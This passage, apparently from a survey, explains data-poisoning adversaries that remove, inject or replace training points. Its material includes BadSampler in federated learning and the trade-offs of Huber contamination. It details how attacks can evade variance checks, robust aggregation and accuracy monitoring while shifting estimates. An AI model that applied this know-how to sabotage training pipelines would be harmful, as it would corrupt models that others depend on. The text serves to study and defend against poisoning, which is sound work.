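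To change a chosen prediction, the most useful points to delete are often the nearest ones. In a test on handwritten digits, Barash and colleagues trained on 400 images of two digits and deleted 20, or 5 percent. When the attacker knew the exact configuration of the classifier, the genetic attack on a small neural network succeeded in all 50 trials. On IMDB film reviews, it changed the chosen prediction 80 percent of the time. With 50,000 reviews, the cap of √*n* deletions is about 223, less than half a percent of the reviews.

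Success rates were much lower when the attacker did not know the configuration. For small colour photographs in ten classes, with 250 training images per class, the nearest-neighbour attack changed the prediction of three standard image networks in 14, 15 and 25 percent of trials. On the two networks where it was compared with a published benchmark of poisoning attacks, it averaged 14.5 percent, against 8.5 percent for the benchmark. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of the experiments, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attacks.

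The main tables list only the best results for each dataset, so these rates are nearer the top of the range than the middle. The attacker could also choose points from the whole training set. In federated learning, an adversary can normally delete points only from the clients it controls, and other clients may hold many similar points. Barash and colleagues also point out that a defender who knows the dataset's expected size might detect the deletions.

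### Clients that choose which of their own points to train on

*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) applies the idea to federated learning and targets the model's overall accuracy. The adversary can read the data on a compromised client but cannot change it. Instead, it replaces the sampler, the part of the training program that decides which data points to use next. A normal sampler picks points at random, but the malicious one favours genuine, correctly labelled images that are hard for the model and neglects easy ones. The aim is to make the model fit the selected images but lose accuracy on ordinary ones.

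Two samplers were tested. The simpler one ranks a client's images by how badly a separate small network classifies them, and trains only on the hardest. With the main settings, it keeps a pool of 64 images. The other learns by trial and error which level of difficulty does the most harm. It receives a reward whenever the separate network's error on held-out images goes up.

The experiments used 100 clients, of which the adversary controlled 10. The server picked 10 clients per round for 250 rounds, so on average one compromised client took part in each round. Without an attack, a simple image network reached 59.10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The accuracies under attack were as follows:

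| How the server combines updates | Hardest images only | Learned sampler | Flipped labels, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 40.92 | 39.80 | 57.21 |
| Trimmed mean | 52.24 | 49.04 | 58.89 |
| Krum, which picks an update close to many others | 50.12 | 50.09 | 58.99 |
| FLTrust, which compares updates with the server's own | 51.21 | 50.12 | 59.00 |

Under plain averaging, the learned sampler caused a loss of 19.3 points. The three robust rules roughly halved that loss, to between 9 and 10 points, whereas they almost eliminated the damage from false labels. Liu and colleagues explain that the compromised clients still train properly on genuine data, so their updates resemble honest ones and are hard to catch with a rule that looks for abnormal updates.

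The attack was weaker when the client used a larger pool of hard images and so withheld less of its data. Enlarging the pool from 64 to 256 images reduced the loss under plain averaging from 18.2 to 10.2 points. Using five compromised clients instead of ten reduced it to 7.3. A separate attack that trained on all the images but in a harmful order caused a loss of only 3.7 points, which suggests that selecting the images causes most of the damage.

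However, BadSampler isn't a pure removal attack, because the malicious sampler also draws the same hard images repeatedly. The client therefore does as much training as before and doesn't have to report a smaller dataset. If it had lost most of its images, it would have less to train on, and the server would give its update less weight. If the clients share the 48,000 training images equally, each has 480, so a pool of 64 leaves out 87 percent of a malicious client's images at any one time. Across all clients, that corresponds to a removal budget of nearly 9 percent, concentrated on a tenth of the clients.

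The attack was also less stealthy than intended. It was meant to lower accuracy on new images while keeping accuracy on the training images high. In the test with plain averaging, the learned sampler also reduced training accuracy from 63.73 to 49.17 percent, and a server tracking it could have noticed the problem. The learned sampler came closer to its goal on ResNet-18, a larger network. Training accuracy fell from 92.34 to 87.92 percent, while test accuracy fell by more than 10 points. The results cover two image datasets, and the tests of the robust rules used only one network.

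### Hiding data with limited probability

Two papers from 2026 study a weaker removal adversary, which can make a point more likely to disappear but cannot guarantee its deletion. Their model, called "realizable contamination", dates from 2024. In the definition from *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026), the adversary chooses a function *r*(*x*) with values between 0 and ε, and each point with value *x* goes missing with probability *r*(*x*). The learner receives a blank in place of each missing point, so it can count the missing points.

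They give two examples from medicine: people with depression are more likely to return incomplete questionnaires, and patients who tolerate a treatment badly are more likely to drop out of a trial. In both cases the missing values differ systematically from those that remain, but some of the affected people still provide data.

Ordinary removal can reduce a value's share of the visible data to zero. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) shows that under realizable contamination, the share can't fall below 1 − ε times the original. With ε = 0.2, an ordinary removal adversary can delete every 7 and 8 from a large population distributed like the ten points, which lowers the mean from 5 to 4.375. A realizable adversary lowers the mean most by hiding a fifth of the points at each value from 5 upwards, which reduces it only to 4.84.

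This lower limit makes *consistent* estimation possible for normal data, so the error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the learner must decide whether a normal distribution with variance 1 has mean 0 or mean 0.1. The adversary must leave at least 90 percent of the true density visible at every value. Near the centre, the two candidate densities differ by less than 10 percent, so the adversary can hide the difference. But the ratio of the density with mean 0.1 to the density with mean 0 grows exponentially with *x*. Above *x* = 1.10, this ratio exceeds 1/0.9, and hiding a tenth of the larger density no longer makes the two look alike. With enough points from that region, the learner can rule out one of the candidates.

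The price is the number of points. The smaller the difference between the candidates, the further out the learner has to look:

| Difference between the two candidate means | They conflict above | Share of points that far out, if the mean is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | about 1 in 7 |
| 0.05 | 2.13 | about 1 in 60 |
| 0.02 | 5.28 | about 1 in 15 million |

This agrees with the formula that Diakonikolas and colleagues quote for the necessary sample size. Part of that formula grows like the exponential of (log(1/(1 − ε))/δ)², where δ is the target error. Consistency therefore means that arbitrarily small errors are possible in principle, but in practice an error of 0.1 is achievable at this level of contamination and 0.01 is not.

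The method works even when ε is above one half. If the adversary can hide up to 60 percent of the points at any value, at least 40 percent remain visible at every value, and the tails still reveal the difference. But the learner must know the shape of the tails in advance, and an ordinary removal adversary can remove them entirely. Real data also may not have normal tails, and the estimator gets its information from the rarest points, where a normal distribution usually fits worst.

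The model fits one situation in federated learning well. Suppose every client holds one point from the same distribution, and an adversary takes over a random 10 percent of the clients. It can block their points but not change them. A point with value *x* then goes missing only if its client is compromised, which has a probability of at most 0.1 for every *x*. The server knows which clients it asked, so it can tell which points are missing. Verchand and colleagues' version also allows points from uncompromised clients to go missing at random, as happens when phones lose their connection. The model does not cover an adversary that chooses clients based on their data, or one that deletes the top values in every client at once.

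### The cost of computing the answer

With many coordinates, computing time is a problem as well as the amount of data. The straightforward method applies the one-dimensional test along a dense set of directions. The number of directions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so a computer could not finish the calculation for even a few hundred coordinates.

Verchand and colleagues compare how many points efficient methods need with how many are needed when computing time is unlimited. Here *d* is the number of coordinates, ρ is the permitted error, and ε is fixed. Any method needs roughly *d* × e^(1/ρ²) points, and that many are enough if computing time is unlimited. Efficient methods of several widely used types need roughly *d*^(1/ρ²). For 100 coordinates and an error of 0.5, ignoring constants, the first formula gives about 5,500 points and the second gives 100 million. Verchand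 and colleagues also construct an efficient algorithm that needs close to *d*^(1/ρ²) points.

Diakonikolas and colleagues found essentially the same gap. Their lower bound applies to *statistical query* algorithms, which learn about the data only through averages of bounded functions, each accurate to within some tolerance. The proof constructs an adversary that first uses half its budget to make the visible data match a standard normal distribution over a wide central interval. It then adjusts the hiding probabilities slightly near the centre until the averages of *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on, up to a high power, exactly match those of the standard normal. Only one direction in the high-dimensional space contains any information about the true mean. To find it, an algorithm must make exponentially many queries or use averages so precise that estimating them would take an enormous sample.

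The paper's own algorithm looks for effects that such an adversary cannot hide. After a rough first estimate, it computes averages of products of up to about (log(1/(1 − ε))/δ)² coordinates. If the first estimate is still wrong in some direction, at least one of these averages must be unusually large in that direction. Only a few directions can have large averages, and their number doesn't depend on *d*, so the exhaustive search becomes computationally feasible within that set.

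The lower bounds in both papers cover only restricted families of algorithms, so neither paper proves that every fast method fails, though these families include most of the known techniques for such problems. The gap depends on the task. For linear regression, where the model predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others, Verchand and colleagues prove that a simple, fast method comes close to the best possible accuracy.

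### When a few points carry all the information

The limit σ√(ε/(1 − ε)) applies to means, but *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) proves that for some learning problems, deleting even a small share of the data makes learning impossible.

A problem of this kind consists of a set of possible classifiers and a set of possible distributions of the data. It is *learnable* if, for any target accuracy, some number of labelled examples is enough to find a classifier that accurate with high probability, whichever classifier and distribution are the true ones. The construction starts from a known problem that a learner can solve if it knows which distribution the data come from, but not otherwise. Hopkins and colleagues then give each distribution an extra point that occurs in no other, so seeing that point identifies the distribution.

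With the tags, the problem becomes learnable. If a tag has a weight of 2.5 percent, a few hundred examples will almost certainly include it. The tag identifies the distribution, so the learner can use the method that works for it. Suppose an adversary may delete 5 percent of the sample. Among 1,000 examples there are about 25 copies of the tag, and the adversary can delete 50 points, so it removes every copy. The learner is left with the original, unlearnable problem. A larger sample doesn't help, because the adversary's budget grows in proportion to the number of tags. The same construction works for any budget, however small, if the tags are made rare enough.

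The deleted points in this example matter because nothing else in the data can replace them. They are not far from anything, since the problem involves no distances. The construction is artificial, but a federated dataset may contain similar rare points, such as the few records that show which of two sensor types a hospital uses.

Something similar happens when the learner has to reconstruct a whole distribution instead of a classifier. One can reasonably require that its error, measured in total variation distance, stay within some constant multiple of the fraction of points deleted once the sample is large enough. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) report in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* that for some families of distributions that can be learned from clean data, no constant is large enough under removal. This was already known for an adversary that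 thins out the distribution before sampling, without seeing the points. They also construct a single removal strategy that requires no knowledge of the true distribution and defeats every learner for one such family.

*Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) proves that if a suitable learner exists for each known deletion share, then a single learner works for all of them without being given the share in advance, with a constant three times as large. The single learner runs the others for a range of assumed shares and selects among their answers.

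## Calculating the damage from injecting points

An injection adversary makes up its own points, so the clean data do not limit how far out they can lie. If the clean sample has mean *m* and the *k* injected points have mean *r*, the learner's mean is (*nm* + *kr*)/(*n* + *k*). It differs from *m* by

(ε/(1 + ε)) × (*r* − *m*)

The size of the shift follows almost the same formula as for removal, with 1 + ε in place of 1 − ε. But *r*, which was an average of genuine points, can now be any number, so a single point can do unlimited damage. To raise the mean of the ten-point dataset from 5 to 1,000, the adversary adds one point with the value 10,950. With a larger sample, the adversary only has to choose a larger number. Among a million genuine points, the false one must be about a million times as far from the genuine mean as the shift it causes.

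For an unprotected mean, the damage depends on which values the server accepts, not on the tails of the clean data. If the server accepts only values from 0 to 10, the worst two points to add are two 0s or two 10s. With ε = 0.2, adding two 0s lowers the mean by 0.833, to 4.167. Removing two points lowered it by at most 0.625.

| Points injected | Mean | Median | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 3 |
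| 0 and 0 | 4.167 | 4.5 | 5.97 |
| 2 and 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 and 4 | 4.833 | 4.5 | 2.64 |
| 0 and 10 | 5 | 5 | 6.67 |

Moving the false points outwards shifts the mean further but not the median. Injecting two 4s shifts the median as much as injecting two 0s, because the median depends only on the false points being below the centre. The two 4s also reduce the variance, so a server that checks for unusual spread would not detect them. Injecting 0 and 10 does not change the mean or median but more than doubles the variance, whereas removing two points cannot raise it above 3.75.

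### The range the server accepts

The server sometimes has to accept values well outside the range of the genuine data. Under local differential privacy, for example, each user adds random noise to a value before sending it, so that the server learns little about any one person. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of adding this noise to a value between −1 and 1. One method sends either a fixed positive number or its negative, chosen at random with odds that depend on the true value. By the paper's formula, the fixed number is 2.16 at a privacy setting of 1 and about 20 at the stricter setting of 0.1.

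At the stricter setting, an honest user with a value near 0 reports 20 about half the time. A false user can report 20 every time, and each report is one an honest user could have sent. This does 20 times the damage of a false value of 1. Another standard method adds noise with no upper limit, so the server cannot rule out any report. Zhao and colleagues reduce the range by clipping extreme values. Clipping biases the estimate, but they calculate the bias exactly and correct it, which lets them clip more tightly than earlier methods.

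### How far the median moves

Suppose a large clean sample of *n* points comes from a standard normal distribution, and the adversary adds *k* = 0.1*n* points far above the centre. The median of the resulting 1.1*n* points has 0.55*n* points below it, all of them genuine. In a standard normal distribution, 55 percent of the probability lies below 0.126, so the median moves from 0 to 0.126.

Removing the top tenth of the points also moves the median by 0.126, but downwards. The two shifts are exactly the same size because the median depends only on how many points lie on each side. Adding *k* points above it or deleting *k* points from below it leaves *k* more points above than below. In both cases the median moves past *k*/2 genuine points until the two counts are equal. Likewise, in the ten-point dataset, adding two 0s gives a median of 4.5, and so does deleting 7 and 8.

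The results agree only if *k* is the same. If "10 percent" means the share of the corrupted sample that is false, as in Huber's model, the adversary adds *n*/9 points and the median moves by 0.140.

The standard normal curve has a height of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, at its centre. For a small budget ε, moving from the centre past a share ε/2 of the points therefore takes a distance of about (ε/2) × √(2π) = √(π/2) × ε, or about 1.25ε.

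### Far points do more harm but are easier to reject

A server that wants to keep using the mean can discard points that lie too far out. The adversary then has to choose between points that do a lot of harm and points that will pass. Suppose there are 10,000 genuine points from a standard normal distribution, and the adversary adds 100 points, all at about the same distance above the centre:

| Distance of the false points | Shift in the mean if they pass | Genuine points at least that far above the centre |
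|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | about 1,590 |
| 2 | 0.020 | about 230 |
| 3 | 0.030 | about 13 |
| 4 | 0.040 | usually none |
| 10 | 0.099 | none |

If the false points are at a distance of 4 or more, the server can reject them all and lose almost no genuine points. If they are at a distance of 2, discarding everything from 2 upwards also removes about 230 genuine points, which lowers the mean by 0.055, more than the attack raised it. Cutting both tails at 2 avoids that bias but removes about 455 genuine points, and an adversary that knows the cut-off will put its points just inside it.

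The best place for the adversary to hide false points is roughly where genuine points become just as rare. For a budget of 1 percent, that is 2.33 standard deviations out. Points placed there shift the mean by 0.023, nearly twice the 0.0125 by which the same attack could move the median. The distance grows slowly as the budget ε shrinks, like √(log(1/ε)), and multiplying it by ε gives the ε√(log(1/ε)) shift for false points hidden in the tails.

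A single extreme point can also decide the result of a standard hypothesis test, because the test multiplies together how strongly each point favours one distribution over the other. Vallinayagam and colleagues describe Huber's solution from 1965, which caps each point's influence in both directions. With the right caps, no other test has a better worst case when an adversary injects points.

With many coordinates, distance from the centre becomes a poor way to identify false points. Genuine points with 100 standard normal coordinates lie about 10 from the centre, so a false point can lie 10 out along one chosen direction and be no farther away than the rest. If 100 such points join 10,000 genuine ones, they shift the mean by 0.099, about eight times the most they could shift the median along that direction. With 10,000 coordinates, the false points can lie 100 out, and the mean shifts by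 0.99. Hopkins and Li (2019) also note in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* that discarding points by their distance leaves an error that grows with the number of dimensions.

### Why no estimator does better than the median

In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error in Huber's model. If the data come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and ε is small, no algorithm has a better than even chance of estimating the mean with an error below about 1.25ε. The proof uses two normal distributions that an adversary can turn into the same corrupted distribution.

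With a budget of *k* = 0.1*n*, the two means are −0.126 and 0.126. The curves cross at 0, and the area under whichever curve is higher at each point is 1.1.

- If the true mean is −0.126, the adversary adds points above 0, where the other curve is higher, until the two heights match. This takes a weight of 0.1.
- If the true mean is 0.126, it does the same below 0.

Whichever mean is true, the learner's points come from the same distribution, which is the higher of the two curves at each point, divided by 1.1. This distribution is symmetric around 0, so the best guess is 0, which is off by 0.126 however much data the learner has. The median's largest shift is also 0.126, so in one dimension no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median.

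The lower bound for removal came from two distributions the same distance apart. In general, an adversary can make two distributions with total variation distance *k*/*n* indistinguishable by either adding *k* points or deleting *k*. The lower bound on the error is therefore the same for both adversaries, as is the shift in the median.

The false points in this proof lie close enough to the centre that no rule for discarding outliers would remove them. For a small budget, their average distance from the centre is 1.25 standard deviations, and about 86 percent of them lie within 2.

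The proof relies on the adversary's freedom to choose any distribution for its points. Verchand and colleagues mention recent work on "mean-shift contamination", in which each false point has the same normal noise as a genuine one and the adversary chooses only where to centre it. This rules out the attack above, whose false points all lie on one side of 0, because normal noise would scatter some of them onto the other side. The error can then shrink to zero as the sample grows, although the number of points needed rises exponentially as the target error falls.

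### What the learner must know about the clean data

The 1.25ε figure applies when the learner knows that the clean data are normal with variance 1. Hopkins and Li point out that robust estimation of the mean is impossible with no assumptions. In the earlier dataset, nine points equal 1 and one equals 91. If one point may be false, the clean mean could be 1 or 10, and replacing 91 with ever larger numbers widens the gap without limit.

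The tails of the clean data therefore matter after all once the server defends itself, because they determine what it can safely reject. Hopkins and Li give the best possible rates for the first three rows below, and Diakonikolas and colleagues give the others:

| What the learner knows | Smallest possible error, up to a constant | At ε = 0.01, ignoring the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No limit | No limit |
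| The variance is at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.1 |
| The average fourth power of the distance from the mean is at most 1 in every direction | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| The tails are about as thin as a normal distribution's | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.021 |
| The data are normal with variance 1 | ε | 0.01 |

The proof for thin tails shows why knowing the exact shape of the clean distribution helps. Suppose the clean distribution is a standard normal that lacks its top 1 percent, so its mean is −0.027. An injection adversary can add the missing tail, and the learner then receives data from a standard normal. The same would happen if the clean distribution lacked its bottom 1 percent, so that its mean was 0.027, and the adversary added that tail. The learner can exclude both possibilities only if the clean data are known to be normal.

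### An efficient method for many coordinates

In many dimensions, an estimator can achieve an error of order ε by choosing an answer close to the median along every direction. But as with removal, there are far too many directions to check. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* gives an algorithm that achieves the same order of error in feasible time if the adversary can only add points.

It relies on a trace that false points leave in the variance. If a share ε of false points shifts the mean by *R* in some direction, those points must lie *R*/ε out on average. They therefore add about ε × (*R*/ε)², or *R*²/ε, to the variance in that direction. If the variance exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times ε, the shift is also at most a constant times ε. Standard linear algebra quickly finds the directions in which the variance is too large, so the algorithm can ignore the others. It works as follows:

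1. Get a rough estimate of the mean from an older algorithm, with an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)).
2. Find all the perpendicular directions in which the variance exceeds 1 by more than a constant times ε.
3. If there are more than a constant times log(1/ε) of them, measure how far each point lies from the estimated centre in those directions taken together. Discard the points whose distance is improbably large and return to step 2.
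4. If only a few such directions remain, compute medians along a dense set of directions within the small space they span, and combine them. In all other directions, use the ordinary mean.

Step 3 detects false points that look normal in each direction taken separately. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the false points lie 2.5 standard deviations out in each of ten directions. That distance is unremarkable in one direction, but over all ten the squared distance is 62.5. Only one genuine point in 100 exceeds 23, and about one in a billion exceeds 62.5. The adversary could instead put a different tenth of the false points in each direction, but the combined shift would then be only about 0.8ε, which is less than the error that no estimator can avoid. If the adversary puts all its points in one direction, the medians in step 4 limit the damage.

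The search in step 4 takes time exponential in the number of remaining directions. Because that number is of order log(1/ε), the time grows only as a power of 1/ε. The final error is close to √π × ε, or 1.77ε, which is √2 times the lower bound. The extra factor comes from combining the medians, which confine the true mean to a region at most 2.5ε across. The smallest ball that covers such a region can have a radius of up to 1.77ε.

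The original proof was not optimised to use little data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it requires *d*⁶/ε² points for *d* coordinates, or 10¹⁶ points when *d* = 100 and ε = 0.01. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to about *d*/ε², or a million points, with a running time close to that of computing an ordinary mean. Its algorithm picks random directions of high variance, so the adversary cannot arrange its points to avoid the directions the filter will examine. The paper also obtains an error of order ε for linear regression. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) treats means with only a few non-zero coordinates. The number of points it requires depends on the square of the number of non-zero coordinates, and hardly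 at all on the total number of coordinates.

All these results assume data close to normal, and the fast methods for estimating the mean also require a known covariance, which describes the spread in every direction. When the covariance is unknown, the 2017 method still has an error of order ε, but its running time grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε.

### Where the proof needs every genuine point

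The filter in step 3 discards some genuine points by mistake, and the proof bounds how many. Let ψ be the share of false points still in the sample and φ the share of genuine points discarded. Each round of filtering must reduce ψ + φ log(1/φ). Because the adversary has deleted nothing, φ starts at 0 and the quantity starts at ε. The filter can therefore never discard more than about ε/log(1/ε) of the genuine points.

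The proof penalises lost points so heavily because they may be the farthest out, and those contribute most to the variance. In a standard normal sample, the outermost 1 percent of points contributes about 0.085 of the total variance of 1. With ε = 0.01, the algorithm tests for an excess variance of order 0.01. If an adversary could delete the outermost points, the drop in variance would hide a much larger excess caused by false points. The proof would then fail at its central step, and the known efficient methods for combined corruption have a larger error, of order ε√(log(1/ε)).

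*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* uses "strong contamination model" for an adversary that sees the genuine points but can only add to them, whereas later papers use the same name for an adversary that replaces points. The paper's "subtractive adversary" adds points as well as removing them.

### When the attacker can only add

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) argue in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that injection is normally the realistic model because an attacker who hasn't broken into the defender's database can't change what is already there. They say an attacker can send false data directly to a system that collects it, such as a chatbot or a spam filter, or put it on the web and wait for someone to scrape it. New accounts also fit the model, and Zhao and colleagues report that attackers can buy fake ones cheaply.

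Finding points that harm a neural network is harder than finding points that distort a mean, because their effect appears only after training. Lu and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker moves first and the defender then trains on the combined data. Their attack trains a second network to produce tens of thousands of false points at once, while most earlier attacks built them one by one.

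Injection is still the right model for a system that accepts a fixed number of points, as long as the genuine points left out are random. If the attacker can influence which ones are left out, for instance by flooding the system at the hours when one group of users is usually online, the attack combines injection with removal.

The model also understates the threat when the attacker controls existing accounts or devices. An attacker who takes over a phone can replace its owner's data with false data, and one who edits a web page before it is scraped can delete accurate text as well as add false text. A guarantee proved only for added points does not cover either case.

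## Judging why removal followed by injection is harder to defend against

To lower the mean of the ten-point dataset as much as possible, the combined adversary deletes the two largest values, 7 and 8, and adds two zeros, the smallest values the server accepts. The learner receives 0, 0, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6. These add up to 35, so the mean drops from 5 to 3.5. The median drops from 5 to 4, and the variance rises from 3 to 4.45.

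In general, let *r* be the mean of the deleted points and *a* the mean of the added ones. The sum of the sample changes by *k*(*a* − *r*) while the number of points stays at *n*, so the mean shifts by

ε × (*a* − *r*)

Here that is 0.2 × (0 − 7.5) = −1.5. The table below compares this attack with others. Each deletion and each addition counts as one edit, so replacing two points takes four edits.

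| Attack | Edits | Points left | Mean | Median | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Delete 7 and 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.375 | 4.5 | 1.73 |
| Add two 0s | 2 | 12 | 4.167 | 4.5 | 5.97 |
| Replace 8 with 0 | 2 | 10 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.96 |
| Replace 7 and 8 with two 0s | 4 | 10 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.45 |
| Delete 6, 6, 7 and 8 | 4 | 6 | 3.833 | 4 | 1.14 |
| Add four 0s | 4 | 14 | 3.571 | 4 | 7.24 |

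With a budget of *k* = 2, the combined attack shifts the mean almost twice as far as injection alone but raises the variance less. Four differences could explain its strength: the adversary makes more edits, the learner can no longer detect the attack by counting points, the deletions can hide traces of the additions, and the learner can assume neither that every visible point is genuine nor that every genuine point is present.

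### Twice as many edits

Removal alone shifts the mean by 0.625 and injection alone by 0.833. These shifts sum to 1.458, close to the combined attack's 1.5. The difference arises because removal or injection alone changes the number of points the learner divides by.

The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the same budget allows the combined adversary four edits and the others only two. An injection adversary with four edits lowers the mean to 3.571, nearly as far as the combined attack does. All three adversaries lower the median to exactly 4 with four edits. With two edits, the combined adversary can replace only one point, which lowers the mean slightly less than adding two zeros does.

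The same holds for a large sample of *n* points from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the adversary deletes the top 10 percent of the points and adds as many far below the centre. Half of the resulting *n* points lie below the new median, and 0.1*n* of those are false, so 0.4*n* are genuine. The median therefore moves to −0.253, whereas either one-sided attack with a 10 percent budget moves it by 0.126. But deleting the top 20 percent moves the median as far as the combined attack does, because it leaves 0.8*n* points, 0.4*n* of them below the median. Adding 20 percent far below the centre gives the same result.

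No estimator can improve on the median's worst case here either. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means −0.253 and 0.253 have a total variation distance of 0.2. Their equal mixture is at distance 0.1 from each, so a combined adversary with a 10 percent budget can produce it from either one. The learner cannot tell which mean is correct, so its error must be at least 0.253 in one of the two cases. A one-sided adversary needs a 20 percent budget to do the same. For the mean of a one-dimensional normal distribution, the combined adversary's advantage therefore comes entirely from making more edits.

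The fair way to compare the adversaries depends on how much effort each change takes. An attacker who controls a phone can replace a point as easily as add one, so it makes sense to compare the adversaries at the same *k*. But if the attacker has to buy fake accounts to add points and find a separate way to keep genuine users out, replacing a point takes more work than adding one.

### A count that no longer reveals the attack

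When a client known to hold ten points reports eight or twelve, the learner can detect a one-sided attack and tell how large it is, so it can set its defence to the right budget. A combined attack leaves the count at ten, so the learner can't infer the attack or its size from the count. The size matters because, as Vallinayagam and colleagues showed, a test designed for a budget slightly below the true one can fail completely.

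The count also determines a client's weight in the federated average. Suppose the attacked client is averaged with an honest one that also holds ten points with mean 5. Removal reduces the attacked client's weight, so the joint mean falls only to 85/18 = 4.72. The combined attack keeps the client's full weight and lowers the joint mean to 85/20 = 4.25.

Still, hiding the change in count explains only a small part of the difficulty. Few servers have a trustworthy record of how many points each client should hold, and hiding the change does no damage in itself. If the adversary deletes 7 and 8 and adds two 5s, the count returns to ten and the median to 5, while the mean is 4.5, which is higher than after the deletion alone.

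### Deletions that hide the added points

Many defences check for the increase in variance that false points cause. A combined adversary can cancel that increase by deleting genuine points from the tails. If it replaces 7 and 8 with two values of 1.2 instead of two zeros, the mean still falls by 1.26, to 3.74, but the variance stays at 3.00.

An injection adversary can't do this, because if it keeps the variance at or below 3, it can shift the mean by at most 0.32 with two points and 0.59 with four. A removal adversary can shift the mean by 1.17 by deleting the four largest values, but this reduces the variance to 1.14. A server that knew the normal variance and checked for both increases and decreases could detect either of these attacks but would miss the combined one. The combined adversary keeps this advantage when all three adversaries have the same number of edits, so the advantage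 doesn't come from extra edits.

The effect is similar in a large normal sample. With a budget of 1 percent, the combined adversary can delete the top 1 percent of the points, which contribute 0.072 to the total variance of 1. It then adds false points at −2.74, which contribute about as much variance as the deletion removed, so the variance stays at 1 while the mean shifts by 0.054. An injection adversary that keeps the variance at 1 can shift the mean by only 0.010, or 0.020 if it may add 2 percent. With equal numbers of edits, the combined adversary can shift the mean 2.7 times as far. With a budget of 0.1 percent the ratio is 3.4, and it grows slowly as the budget shrinks.

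A more careful server could also check the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is zero for a normal distribution but −0.24 after the attack above. With many coordinates, such checks require a lot of computation, because a dataset with 100 coordinates has 171,700 different averages of products of three coordinates and 4.4 million of products of four. The adversary can also choose its deletions and additions so that these averages look like those of a normal distribution.

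### What fast algorithms lose

With unlimited computing time, a learner can estimate the mean of a normal distribution with known covariance with an error of order ε, even under combined corruption. For *d* coordinates it needs about *d*/ε² points, the same order as for clean data. The fast algorithm described earlier matches that error under injection, but the known fast algorithms for combined corruption have an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)). They filter out added points but don't correct for deleted ones. Their guarantee still holds because deletion can shift the mean of normal data by at most an amount of order ε√(log(1/ε)).

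Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, give evidence that this loss is unavoidable. Their result covers statistical query algorithms, which learn about the data only through averages. The proof hides the corruption in a single direction:

1. Take a normal distribution on a line with a mean slightly above 0. In the central region, where nearly all its points lie, adjust the density by adding a polynomial. The polynomial is positive in some places and negative in others, so the adversary must add points in some places and delete them in others.
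2. Choose the polynomial so that the averages of *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on, up to some power *m*, exactly match those of a standard normal distribution with mean 0. For small ε, the adversary can do this within its budget even if the true mean is a large multiple of ε.
3. Place this distribution along one unknown direction in a space with *d* coordinates, and make the data standard normal in every perpendicular direction.

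An algorithm that computes averages of products of up to *m* coordinates learns nothing, because these averages all match those of uncorrupted data with mean 0. It could compute averages of products of *m* + 1 coordinates, but there are roughly *d*^(*m*+1) of these. Searching for the hidden direction is also hard, because the data look almost perfectly normal along a randomly chosen direction, and the space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so ruling out one gives almost no information about the rest.

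In this construction, *m* is of order (log(1/ε))^(1/4). To achieve an error of order ε, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or averages so precise that estimating them would take about *d* raised to a power of order *m* samples. As ε shrinks, this number exceeds any fixed power of *d*. The same holds for any error that improves on ε√(log(1/ε)) by more than a constant factor in the exponent of the logarithm.

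Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves an error of order ε in time of about *d* to a power of order √(log(1/ε)). It first runs the ordinary filter, then checks averages of products of more and more coordinates. If an average is too large, the algorithm uses it to find and discard false points. At the end, only a few directions still look abnormal, and the algorithm searches those exhaustively. The time needed to achieve the optimal error therefore lies between the two bounds.

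The lower bound can't apply to injection alone, because a fast algorithm achieves an error of order ε in that case. This is the clearest evidence that combining removal and injection does more than give the adversary extra edits. Doubling an injection adversary's budget only doubles the error, while the extra factor in the error under combined corruption grows without limit as ε shrinks.

In practice, the loss is modest. The factor √(log(1/ε)) is about 2.1 for a budget of 1 percent and 3.7 for a budget of one in a million. The exponent in the lower bound depends on (log(1/ε))^(1/4), which is only about 1.5 and 1.9 at those budgets and is multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore describes behavior as ε becomes extremely small and gives no concrete running time for a server facing 1 percent corruption. It also covers only statistical query algorithms, though these include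 most standard techniques.

The gap also depends on knowing that the clean data are normal. If we know only that the tails are thin, the server loses the same factor under injection. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved this lower bound in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*.

Some computational gaps exist even when the adversary can only add points. Suppose only *s* of the mean's coordinates are non-zero. With unlimited time, about *s* log *d* points are enough for a fixed accuracy, but the 2016 paper proves that fast statistical query algorithms need close to *s*² even against this adversary.

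### Losing both guarantees

Vallinayagam and colleagues give an example that shows how much it helps a learner to know that every visible point is genuine, or that every genuine point is present. A learner has to decide which of two distributions produced its data, where each point can take one of three values:

| Value | Probability under *P* | Probability under *Q* |
|---|---|---|
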